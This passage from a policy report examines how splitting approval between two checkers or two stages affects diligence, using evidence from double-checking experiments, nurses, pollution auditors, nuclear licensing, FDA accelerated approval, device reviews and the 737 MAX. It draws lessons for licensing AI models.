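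People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3, although both groups examined nearly the whole of each board and took about the same time. Both groups said afterwards that they had tried hard, done well and felt responsible for the task, and their ratings did not differ significantly. The people who followed the robot therefore do not seem to have noticed any drop in their attention. Cymek and colleagues suggest that they looked at the defects without properly taking them in, as some airline pilots have done with cockpit displays.

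The finding rests on only five defects and 42 people, so it needs repeating. Trust may explain only part of it, because unmarked defects were also rare. People working alone met 24 defects in every 80 images, while those who followed the robot met no unmarked defects in the first 240. People tend to miss things they seldom find, even when they work without a partner. A reviewer would face this problem too, since a diligent authoriser leaves few faults behind. Airports respond by inserting fake threats into X-ray images of luggage. A licensing body could do the same by planting faults in its test files, and would also learn how many its staff miss.

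These participants didn't seem to be saving effort, and they felt as responsible as people working alone, so neither moral hazard nor diffusion of responsibility describes them well. Penalties and named signatures might therefore have little effect on them, but planting faults in the work they check would at least reveal the problem.

The same thing could happen when officials approve work that an AI system has already checked. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use the term algorithmic loafing for people who follow a machine's recommendations without thinking them through. Their article is a review that offers a hypothesis but no new measurements. Cymek and colleagues chose a physical robot because they expected people to treat it more like a colleague than they would treat software. An official who reads an automated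 safety report might therefore be less inclined to loaf, but rare faults would be just as hard to notice.

### Nurses who check each other's medicines

Some evidence comes from hospitals, where trained staff check each other's work and mistakes can kill. ECRI's *Independent double checks* defines an independent double check as one in which two people check separately and neither knows the other's result. For example, a pharmacist calculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe, and a nurse then recalculates the dose from the original order. In a primed check, the second person already knows what the first concluded, or infers it from the first person's behaviour.

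Primed checks are far more common than independent ones. In *Double checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, 2021), observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Nurses followed the double-checking rule more than 90 per cent of the time, but only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent, according to the systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. Primed checks did not reduce errors or their severity compared with single checks.

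Westbrook's study compares outcomes, so it can't show which of the two nurses became less careful. The result could arise because the second nurse trusts the first or because both relax. Nurses may also have been more careful to double-check the doses they thought riskiest, which would hide some of the benefit of double-checking.

Other hospital evidence is mixed. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, another systematic review, found only 13 studies, three of them randomised, and their quality varied widely. One randomised trial in a working hospital found fewer errors with double checks, about 2.1 per 1,000 medicines given, compared with 3.0 without them.

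A newer trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (*BMJ Quality & Safety*, published online March 2026), tests directly whether the first checker takes less care. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through two-hour simulations. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The researchers had planted errors in the sets, so they could compare how many errors nurses caught when checking alone with how many they caught as first checkers, knowing a colleague would check again.

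Early-career nurses (less than five years' experience) did 26 per cent better alone than as first checkers. The second check brought them no measurable benefit, as double checks caught 67 per cent of errors and single checks 73 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Among experienced nurses, double checks caught 83 per cent and single checks 63 per cent. The effort model in the previous section would predict 67 per cent for double checks by early-career nurses but only 62 per cent for those by experienced nurses, so its match with the early-career result is probably luck.

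Across all nurses, double checks caught 78 per cent of errors and single checks caught 66 per cent. If two checkers each caught 66 per cent and their misses were independent, together they would have caught about 89 per cent. Loafing may explain part of the shortfall, but some errors are probably hard for everybody to spot. Double checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

The less experienced nurses may have relaxed more because they expected a senior colleague to be the better judge, but the reason is unclear. Interview studies that Cymek cites found that staff who double-check medicines tend to defer to authority. The comparison between first checkers and lone checkers was a secondary analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the main result. Still, it is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that first checkers can relax, and the participants were professionals.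 If deference is the cause, the authoriser most at risk would be a new licensing office whose decisions are reviewed by an older and better-staffed agency.

Independence also matters outside hospitals. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people looked for misrouted trains in pairs, and those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. The experiment compares two kinds of teamwork, so it doesn't show whether a first checker was less careful or a second one trusted the first.

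### When someone checks the checker

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when the true emissions were typically higher. In a two-year field experiment, the researchers changed this arrangement for some plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central pool, and having a sample of their readings checked by independent measurement.

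The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the share of plants falsely reported as compliant fell sharply. The plants also reduced their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

Each change gives the auditor a different reason to be accurate. Random assignment prevents a plant from replacing an auditor who reports a violation. Central pay means the auditor no longer depends on the plant for a fee. But an auditor free of the plant's influence could still invent a figure to avoid measuring. The back-check makes this risky, because an invented figure will often differ from a fresh measurement.

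The treated plants got all these changes together, so comparing them with the other plants can't show how much the back-checks contributed. Readings in the old reports cluster just below the standard, which suggests that auditors wrote what their clients wanted. Ending the clients' influence over auditors therefore probably mattered a good deal, and it would be a mistake to credit the whole improvement to the back-checks.

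The experiment measures the accuracy of the first checker's reports. Auditors may also have put in more effort, but one who already knew the true figure could have become honest without working any harder. The second checker's trust in the first isn't a factor, because a back-check is meant to find out whether the first reading was right.

A back-check also gives the first examiner less reason to relax than an ordinary review does, because it covers only a sample and the examiner can't rely on it to correct any particular mistake. It can still expose careless work, so an examiner who would lose money or future work if exposed has a reason to measure carefully.

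### What carries over to agencies

Withholding the first checker's results is the obvious way to stop a second checker from trusting them, but an approval regime can only do this partly. In Cymek's letter search, second inspectors saw every image, whatever the first inspector had decided. A reviewer with a veto sees only the applications that the authoriser has cleared, so the reviewer knows the authoriser's verdict as soon as a file arrives. The regime could disguise the verdict by also sending over some applications that the authoriser had refused, but reviewing them would take a lot of extra work.

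Hiding the authoriser's reasons would be easier. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* recommends that the second nurse finish her own check before she looks at the first nurse's. Reviewers could likewise run their own tests before opening the authoriser's file. They would lose a little time, but they could still use the authoriser's notes to plan further tests.

The lapse of attention in the circuit-board experiment probably carries over fairly well to agencies, because a reviewer's staff also check work that someone competent has already passed. An agency can't detect the lapse by asking those staff, since the participants in the experiment believed they had done a good job.

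The incentives in the laboratory differ from those in an agency. Cymek's participants in the letter search received a flat €20 for about an hour's work, and nobody suffered if they missed an E. An official who clears a dangerous model could lose their career. That risk might make an authoriser more careful than a paid volunteer, or more eager to have a second signature to point to if something goes wrong. Laboratory participants also tend to feel watched, so Cymek and colleagues think that loafing may be greater in real workplaces. It is therefore hard to say whether agency staff would check more or less carefully than the participants did.

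None of these experiments gave anyone a budget to manage. If a licensing office becomes less thorough, the most likely cause may be that a director notices a second office runs the same tests and moves ten testers to another programme. The remaining testers could be as attentive as before, so studies of individual attention would miss the decline. It would show up only in records of staff hours and tests ordered. The decision might even be sensible if no second office repeats the other programme's tests.

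The task also differs, because everyone in Cymek's experiments knew what an E looked like, whereas someone who examines an AI model must first decide what would count as a dangerous ability and how to look for it. McMullan and colleagues found that people were less accurate on checks that needed critical analysis than on those that only needed matching. But according to Cymek, people tend to loaf less on difficult tasks because they feel their own contribution is needed. Two AI authorities might therefore both work hard and still overlook the same danger.

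The Gujarat experiment is closer to real regulation, since it involved working auditors, real fees and two years of reports. But a publicly funded agency doesn't depend on the applicant for its next contract, so random assignment and central pay would help less there than among evaluators whom AI developers choose and pay. Back-checks carry over more easily, if someone outside the authoriser's office does them and the authoriser faces some consequence when a check finds a missed fault.

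A back-check on an AI model would also need better records than one on a chimney. Even if the authoriser was careful, a second test can give a different answer because the developer has updated the model or the testers asked their questions differently. The back-checker would therefore need the exact version the authoriser tested and the prompts and settings used. The authoriser would have to keep these, and the developer would have to agree to a later test.

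## Provisional and final approval in nuclear power and medicine

In most of those experiments, little happened between the first check and the second. But regulators of nuclear power and medicines often judge a project twice, years apart, and in the meantime the applicant builds a power station or sells a drug. The same agency usually makes both decisions, so officials who leave a hard question for later are relying on their successors, and may also be making it harder for them to refuse approval.

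### Permission to build, then permission to operate

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, an American company that wanted to run a nuclear reactor first needed a construction permit, a provisional approval. After building the reactor, it applied for an operating licence, the final approval. The Atomic Energy Commission decided on both, and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), still offers this procedure.

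The NRC can grant the permit before the design is complete. Under the current rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the applicant must describe the proposed design and its main engineering criteria, and identify the major features that protect the public. It can postpone technical details that "can reasonably be left for later consideration", as long as it will supply them in a final safety report. Some safety features may still need research. But before granting the permit, the NRC must conclude that the company can run such a plant safely at the proposed site.

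The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) contains the fullest argument about this procedure. In January 1956 the company applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a fairly new type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. The Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety was at best noncommittal about whether the reactor would be safe to run. The Commission still issued a provisional permit that August, without public hearings, on condition that the company later prove the final design safe.

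Three trade unions objected to the permit, but after long hearings the Commission kept it in force in 1959. It found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk. It also admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material, but it expected research to settle this before the reactor started. The unions argued that the Commission had to be as sure of safety before construction as before operation. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court overturned its decision.

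Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, relied partly on the law's wording. Congress had set up a step-by-step procedure, and the Commission's regulation let it issue a permit on incomplete information. He also argued on practical grounds that reactors were changing quickly and engineers might solve a problem during construction. The unions feared that the Commission could not ignore the company's enormous investment in its final decision. Brennan replied that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment, as its own lawyers conceded, and that the company had knowingly taken the risk. The advisory committee would still have to report publicly, the unions could contest the licence at a hearing and in court, and the reactor would have to reach full power in stages.

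Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, did not find this reassuring. He wrote that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be the architect of a "white elephant". The company wants to save its money, and the agency wants to avoid blame for letting the company waste it. A rule against considering the investment may not remove either pressure, because officials can lean towards approval without mentioning money. The construction schedule gave Douglas's worry some support. According to *Fermi*, an NRC history of the plant, the reactor's main cooling system already contained its sodium coolant in December 1960, six months before the Court ruled.

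Even a firm, rational official may approve a finished nuclear plant that she would have refused before construction. Suppose that a reactor costs $5 billion to build, would produce electricity worth $6 billion after running costs, and carries expected accident costs of $2 billion. Before construction it is a bad project, because it costs $7 billion in total and returns $6 billion. After construction, the $5 billion is a sunk cost, which can't be recovered whatever she decides, so she compares only the $6 billion of electricity with the $2 billion of expected accident costs. Approval now looks like the better choice. She reaches this conclusion by ignoring the sunk cost, so she isn't committing the sunk-cost fallacy. To keep construction from changing her decision, she has to apply a fixed safety standard and disregard how useful the finished plant would be.

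The Commission's staff had noticed the problem before any court did. An internal Atomic Energy Commission memorandum, dated November 29, 1957 in the NRC's index of released papers, *FOIA/PA-2002-0171* (2002), gives two purposes for construction permits. They reassure a company that it is unlikely to spend heavily on a plant it can't run. They also protect the public, because officials review the plans before so much has been spent that they feel pressure to approve the plant. These purposes conflict when a permit is based on incomplete information, because giving the company more confidence that it will get its licence gives the public less confidence that the Commission will refuse one if the problems remain.

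The memorandum proposed interim reviews. The permit would list doubtful features that would be nearly impossible to correct once built, and the Commission would review each one before the company committed money to it. If the problem remained, the Commission could suspend the permit or limit spending on that part of the plant. Officials would also spend less time evaluating designs on too little data. The memorandum acknowledged that these features would rarely be easy to identify in advance, that opponents could use every review to cause delay, and that a company could still spend a lot before anyone had found its project safe.

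The Lake Erie reactor, Fermi 1, eventually received its high-power licence and began tests at higher power in December 1965. The following October, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of coolant and two fuel assemblies started to melt. The operators shut the reactor down without any abnormal release of radiation, and it restarted almost four years later. The accident doesn't clearly vindicate Douglas. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* explains that the zirconium was there to protect the reactor against a meltdown, and it isn't obvious that a fuller review before construction would have caught the mistake. Nor does the licence prove that the Commission acted under pressure, since it would also have granted one if it honestly believed that the reactor met the standard.

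Officials have occasionally refused approval at the last stage. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused to license the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the contractors' work. An appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, and the plant was licensed before the end of the year. The agency may have given way, or the extra evidence may have resolved the doubts.

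### Settling more before construction

The NRC added another route with its rule *Early Site Permits; Standard Design Certifications; and Combined Licenses* (1989). A company can now get a site approved in advance, use a standard design that the NRC has already certified, and apply for a single licence for both construction and operation. In a later notice, the NRC explained that this route allows it to resolve safety and environmental issues early, and that standard designs should make plants safer and more reliable.

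The combined licence still includes a late check, but it is narrower. Before construction, the NRC lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, with a criterion for each, such as the amount of water a pump must deliver. The NRC must then find that the plant meets these criteria before it can operate. Officials can't put off the main design questions, and they have less room to be lenient at the end because test results like the pump's leave little to judgement. The list may miss a problem that nobody thought of before construction, although the NRC can still use its general powers to order changes.

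Companies have started building under combined licences at only two sites. The NRC licensed two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia in 2012, and they entered commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. At V.C. Summer in South Carolina, the owners abandoned two partly built reactors in 2017, after costs rose and the main contractor went bankrupt. A combined licence makes a company less likely to lose its investment because of a late dispute about safety, but the company can still lose it for other reasons. Two sites are too few to show whether combined licences make officials more careful.

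Settling questions early also takes time. Under a later law, reproduced by CounselStack, the NRC must finish its technical review of certain combined-licence applications within 18 months if practicable. The older approach is also still in use. As of May 2026, the NRC's newest set of reactor rules provides for a construction permit that leaves some details for later, as CustomsMobile's *Issuance of construction permits* shows.

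### Selling a drug before the confirming trial

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company normally has to show that its drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. Under accelerated approval, it can start selling the drug based on a surrogate measure, such as the shrinking of a tumour, that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA can grant regular approval if the trial succeeds, or withdraw the drug if it fails.

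Patients can gain a great deal from provisional approval. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. The manufacturer of Keytruda, a widely used cancer drug, says patients got it about three years sooner.

Accelerated approval gives the applicant different incentives from a construction permit. A power company earns nothing from a reactor until it has an operating licence, so it wants a final decision soon. A drug company with accelerated approval is already selling its product, so if it expects the confirming trial to fail, it can earn more by delaying the trial. Patients also take the drug before the final decision, whereas a reactor under construction has no fuel and can't expose anyone to radiation.

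About 60 per cent of accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2025 have led to regular approval, according to the conference abstract *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals*. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines cancer drugs approved on weaker early evidence, from trials in which every patient takes the drug and there is no comparison group. It also examines a similar scheme in China.

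| Approvals | Regular approval | Trial still pending | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US accelerated approvals, 1992–2025 | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| US cancer approvals based on single-arm trials (161) | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Chinese cancer approvals based on single-arm trials (105) | 24% | 74% | 2% |

China may have a low rate of withdrawal because its scheme is newer and because, according to Du and colleagues, companies often apply there only after trials elsewhere have confirmed a benefit, so the low rate isn't necessarily a sign of leniency. In the United States, 23 of the 94 single-arm approvals with a known outcome were withdrawn. Sixteen were withdrawn because the confirming trial missed its target, and the rest because of safety concerns, too few participants or missing data.

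Confirming trials often finish late. HCPLive, a medical news site, describes a study in which 54 of 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 were late. Companies had completed 24 of the 54, a median of 1.8 years after the deadline, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. A 2022 federal investigation found a lower share, with 35 of 104 drugs behind schedule, but it counted only unfinished trials, many of which were not yet due. In Du and colleagues' more recent figures, 18 of the 67 pending US trials had passed their deadline.

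The average wait seems to have shortened. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* that the median time from accelerated to regular approval of cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years for approvals up to 2013 to 2.3 years for later ones. This probably overstates the improvement, because a drug that the FDA approved in 2022 could enter the figures for 2024 only if its trial had finished within about two years. Slower trials from the same year will count later.

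Regular approval also doesn't always mean that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumour growth. A third of those that later won regular approval had not been shown to improve survival or quality of life. Some may still have helped, since patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides part of its effect on survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that a quarter of the drugs it covers had low benefit ratings on a standard European scale when they received regular approval.

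The FDA itself chose some of these weak tests. It asked for evidence on survival in 39 of the 161 US approvals that Du and colleagues examined. In 31 it asked for the response rate, the share of patients whose disease responds to the drug. The original approval is usually based on the same kind of measure. In another 42 approvals, the FDA named no measure.

### Requiring the trial to start first

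At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* notes that the FDA may use this power "as appropriate", or instead require the trial to start within a set time after approval. Congress also created a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs, and companies must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year.

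The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, describes when the agency would normally consider a confirmatory trial underway. OncLive (2025) lists three conditions: the trial has begun to enrol patients, it has a realistic completion date, and the company's progress and plans give enough assurance that the trial will finish on time. The FDA may make exceptions, for example for some rare diseases, according to Akin Gump's *FDA announces draft guidance on accelerated approval*.

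A trial can become harder to run once the drug is on sale, because patients who can get it from their doctor have little reason to join a study in which they might receive something else. Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval* describes this problem as especially serious for rare diseases, where there are few patients to recruit. A company that starts the trial early can enrol many of its participants before the drug goes on sale.

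The FDA's cancer data seem to support the requirement, though they don't show that it speeds up trials. According to Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, regular approval took an average of three years if the trial was under way at the time of accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it began afterwards. Part of that difference is a head start. A five-year trial that starts two years before accelerated approval will finish three years after it, two years sooner than if it had started at approval. Companies with more money or more promising drugs may also start earlier. The requirement still shortens the time that patients spend taking an unconfirmed drug.

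The FDA used the new power in March 2024 to refuse two applications from Regeneron, because the confirming trials for its blood-cancer drug had not progressed far enough, according to Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit*. Of 11 new drugs and biological products that received accelerated approval in 2023, ten had a confirming trial under way or completed, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. But confirming trials often started early even before the FDA had this power. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) reports that for 79 per cent of 102 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022 that later became regular, the trial had begun before accelerated approval.

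Withdrawals of cancer approvals have also become much more common, with six between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. The 2022 law can't explain the whole increase, because the FDA had started to review doubtful approvals before the law passed, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. Most companies withdraw a drug when the FDA asks, and only three have fought a withdrawal. The dispute over Avastin for breast cancer took 11 months and the one over Makena for preterm birth took 30, both under the old procedure. The dispute over the cancer drug Pepaxto took seven months under the new one.

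A stricter second stage could also encourage officials and companies to avoid it. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025, which found an increase in regular approvals based on weaker evidence. A company that gets regular approval from the start doesn't have to run a confirming trial under the accelerated pathway. The study doesn't show that the 2022 law caused the increase, but a regulator that tightens one route to market should check whether applicants move to another.

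### Three effects of deciding twice

The first decision could weaken an approval regime in three ways. The authority that makes it may put off hard questions, the authority that decides later may find it too difficult to refuse, and the applicant may gather weaker evidence once it has permission to proceed. The evidence from nuclear power and medicine is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

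Authorities that decide at the first stage do put off hard questions. The Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged doing so in the Lake Erie case, and every accelerated drug approval postpones proof of clinical benefit. Neither the court case nor the drug statistics compare officials' effort with and without a second stage, so they don't show whether officials also examine applications less carefully because a later decision is coming.

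Two drugs suggest that officials sometimes put off more than they need to. In 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after the agency's outside advisers had voted against regular approval. There was already evidence about whether the drug helped patients, and the advisers had found that evidence inadequate. Exondys 51 treats a muscle-wasting disease by increasing a protein called dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought that patients would need at least 10 per cent of the normal level for a benefit to be reasonably likely. Patients in trials reached less than 1 per cent, but the FDA approved the drug in 2016. In both cases the agency knew the evidence was weak, so the approvals are better evidence of a lower standard than of a less diligent examination.

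Regulators are sometimes slow to refuse final approval, and sometimes they don't refuse it at all. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the same disease as Exondys 51, failed the main test in its confirming trial. Treated patients improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points for those on a placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA still granted regular approval for patients who could walk, partly because families considered improvements on some secondary measures meaningful. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping the drug. Patients and parents protested, and the agency allowed treatment to resume for those who could walk.

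The FDA can also avoid a final decision by leaving an approval provisional. Ocaliva, a liver drug, failed its confirmatory trial, and the FDA refused it regular approval in 2024 but let the company keep selling it. The company withdrew it in 2025 at the FDA's request, after the agency found further safety problems. Exondys 51 remains on sale a decade after its approval, although its manufacturer missed the deadline for confirmatory evidence. A nuclear regulator cannot put off a final decision in this way while letting a finished reactor run, because the reactor stays idle without a licence.

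These cases show that an authority deciding at a late stage may keep a product on the market after disappointing results. The explanation that it does so to avoid the consequences of refusal is an inference, and it is uncertain which consequences matter. Douglas was worried about wasted money, but in the Elevidys case the visible pressure came from families afraid of losing a treatment. Officials may also have thought the evidence was ambiguous. The recent rise in withdrawals suggests that an agency can overcome the pressure if it decides to, at least for cancer drugs, which usually have alternatives.

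*Patterns in oncology drug use after accelerated approval is withdrawn*, in The ASCO Post, reports on several cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials failed. Doctors had already started prescribing the drugs less by the time the FDA's approval ended, between one and 47 months after the results were published. Slow withdrawal of approval therefore does less harm when users can read the evidence and choose something else.

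The late trials are the best-documented sign that applicants gather worse evidence after a provisional approval. Early sale plausibly causes some of the delay by making recruitment harder. The figures don't show how much, because some trials would have been slow anyway, and a company without accelerated approval might never have run one. The FDA is also partly responsible for weak measures, since it can require better ones. A company earns revenue while it waits, which gives it a motive to delay, but late completion alone doesn't show that it acted on that motive.

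### A trained model as a sunk cost

Like the $5 billion spent on the reactor in the earlier example, the cost of training an AI model can't be recovered if a reviewer refuses the model. A reviewer who weighs the remaining costs and benefits may therefore clear a model that an authoriser would rightly have refused before training. Douglas's other worry also applies, because if the reviewer refused the model, the agency that permitted the training run would have to explain why it let a company spend so much on something unusable.

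The nuclear remedy, the combined licence, fits AI less well. It works because engineers can specify before construction what a safe plant has to do. An AI authority could set similar criteria for dangers it already knows about, such as a maximum score on a test of skill at making biological weapons, but not for an ability that appears unexpectedly during training. The final decision on a model therefore has to stay broader than the NRC's check of pumps and valves, so the money already spent has more room to influence it.

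For the same reason, an authoriser who postpones questions about a model's abilities has a better excuse than the Atomic Energy Commission had. The interim reviews proposed in 1957 are a closer match than the combined licence because they resemble the tests that *Certified Safe* recommends at checkpoints during training. Those tests would also take place while the developer could still save money.

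Refusing to approve an AI model may also waste less than refusing to license a reactor. A reactor built in the wrong place is nearly worthless, but a developer can often add safeguards to a refused model, limit who uses it or train it further. Reviewers could then ask for changes instead of having to either approve the model or waste all the work that went into it. However, a refused model can still be stolen, or used inside the company that made it, whereas an unlicensed reactor is harmless until someone loads fuel.

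Accelerated approval is the closer comparison when a developer releases a model before some safety studies are finished. The developer would earn money in the meantime, so it would have the same motive as a drug company to let the studies run late. A regulator could therefore reasonably insist that the studies start before release. Withdrawal is practical only if customers use the model through the developer's computers, where the developer can switch it off, and not if they have downloaded the weights.

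## First examiners and final regulators in other fields

The NRC makes both decisions on a reactor, and the FDA makes both on a drug. In other fields, one body examines and a different body makes the final decision. The first examiner can hope that an outsider will catch its mistakes, and the final regulator has to decide how far to trust work it didn't do. Nobody set up these arrangements to study effort, so the evidence is messy. But it comes from professionals doing their jobs, and American bank supervision is close to a natural experiment.

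### Outside firms that review medical devices

American manufacturers sell many medical devices of low or moderate risk after a 510(k) application, which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under a programme that Congress created in 1997, the manufacturer of an eligible device can first send its application to an accredited outside firm. The firm, which the manufacturer chooses and pays, is the authoriser. It applies the FDA's criteria, asks the manufacturer to correct any faults, and forwards the file with a recommendation. The FDA, as the reviewer, then has 30 days to decide.

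The programme saves the FDA time only if its staff can rely on the firm's memo, and for years they often redid the review instead. In a 2018 plan, *Eliminating Routine FDA Re-Review of Third Party 510(k) Reviews*, the FDA acknowledged that re-review had been routine for many types of devices. It aimed for at least 85 per cent of files to need no substantive re-review by the end of September 2021.

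One sign of re-review is a request for more information, which puts the file on hold. According to the FDA's *MDUFA IV Independent Assessment Final Report*, by the consultancy Booz Allen, 57 per cent of files were put on hold in the 2018 financial year, 44 per cent in 2019 and 35 per cent in 2020. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) lists 64 requests on 233 completed files between October 2022 and March 2026, so at most about 27 per cent of those files were put on hold. Even so, when the FDA met industry negotiators in November 2025, they still identified routine re-review as one of the programme's two problems. The other was that each firm sees too few devices of any one kind to gain much experience with them.

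In a survey that the FDA described to industry in November 2015, its staff reported major issues in 80 per cent of the firms' files. Some firms had not explained why the device was equivalent to an existing one, had not summarised their review, or had not compared the two devices, which is the central task of a 510(k) review. Later audits found fewer deficient files. In 2018, 38 of 75 files drew a letter listing deficiencies. In 2019, 23 of 78 did, although these files still averaged about six deficiencies. Manufacturers could settle many of the deficiencies with a clarification and no new data, which suggests that the problem was often in the paperwork rather than the device.

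This fits the earlier model, in which the authoriser makes less effort because the reviewer will make up for any shortfall. But the firms also had disadvantages. FDA staff can look up the history of earlier devices in proprietary databases that the agency can't share, and they learn from experienced colleagues. Until 2017, the law also allowed outside review of some complex devices that weren't suited to it. Two of the most common faults, in labelling and performance testing, are also common in applications that go straight to the FDA, so manufacturers may be partly to blame. None of these figures compares a firm's effort when the FDA makes the final decision with its effort when the FDA doesn't, so they can't be used to separate carelessness from inexperience.

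The firms recommended clearance in all 233 completed cases. The FDA cleared 203 and refused 9, and the other 21 ended without a decision, mostly through withdrawal. The firms may have approved applications without proper scrutiny, and since manufacturers pay them, they may have the same motive as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. But manufacturers may also have fixed weak applications before the firms made their recommendations, since the firms' initial reviews averaged 74 to 102 days, depending on the year, including time for correcting faults.

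The fall in holds is also ambiguous. Booz Allen took the smaller number of deficiency letters as a sign that the firms' reviews had improved. But the FDA had also promised to re-review less, which would lead it to find fewer deficiencies, and had removed complex, high-risk devices from the eligible list in March 2020. In the first half of the 2026 financial year, the FDA took a median of one day to decide on ten files from one firm, Third Party Review Group. This speed may reflect well-earned trust, very simple devices or a cursory review.

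The 2018 plan contains a better test. The FDA would re-review every file from a new outside reviewer until enough had proved satisfactory. It would then accept a number of files without re-review before auditing one after the decision, and it would lengthen the gap between audits as the reviewer's record grew. A bad audit could bring back full re-review. This back-check would work better if the firm couldn't work out which file was due for an audit. Money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since the FDA told industry in February 2022 that it had spent only about $5 million of the $14 million it had for the programme over five years.

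### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

In aviation, the first examiner can be an employee of the applicant. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks only part of a new airliner itself and authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to approve designs on its behalf. Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

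Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The German broadcaster DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had reacted to a single faulty sensor, which wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall. The FAA asked a panel of experts from American and foreign aviation authorities to review how it had approved the system. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

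The panel found that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did, and was too little involved, to assess the certification work that Boeing proposed, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The FAA had also assigned too few specialists, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, but it did not pass on everything it knew. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the company did not adequately brief regulators about the system. DW reports that Boeing also changed MCAS during certification and communicated the changes poorly. According to the panel, quoted by Reuters, Boeing never evaluated MCAS as "a complete and integrated function" in the documents it sent to the FAA. An FAA engineer might therefore have read each document carefully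 and still not have known what the finished software could do.

The panel found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of its delegated employees. An employee whose managers want a quick approval has a reason to examine the design less strictly, whether or not the FAA will look at it later. This is closer to capture, in which an examiner comes to serve the interests of the company under examination, than to moral hazard, in which the employees would take less care because the FAA could still refuse the aircraft.

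The FAA's limited involvement looks more like the behaviour of the second checkers in the chemical-plant experiment, who checked less once they could see a reliable partner's verdicts. Trust may well have contributed, since Boeing had built airliners for decades. But the FAA also had too few specialists, and its staff had not grasped the feature's importance, so they could hardly have chosen to rely on Boeing for it. The findings don't show how much the FAA would have done with more staff and full information.

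People disagree about whether delegation itself was at fault. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the FAA delegated too much, but it also quotes the panel's view that, with adequate oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". Both can be right, because the FAA can safely delegate routine matters if it keeps the novel and dangerous ones, but it learns which those are largely from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer presents a new system as a small extension of an old one, the agency may delegate exactly the part it should have kept. To delegate safely, a regulator therefore has to do at least enough independent work first to know what it is delegating.

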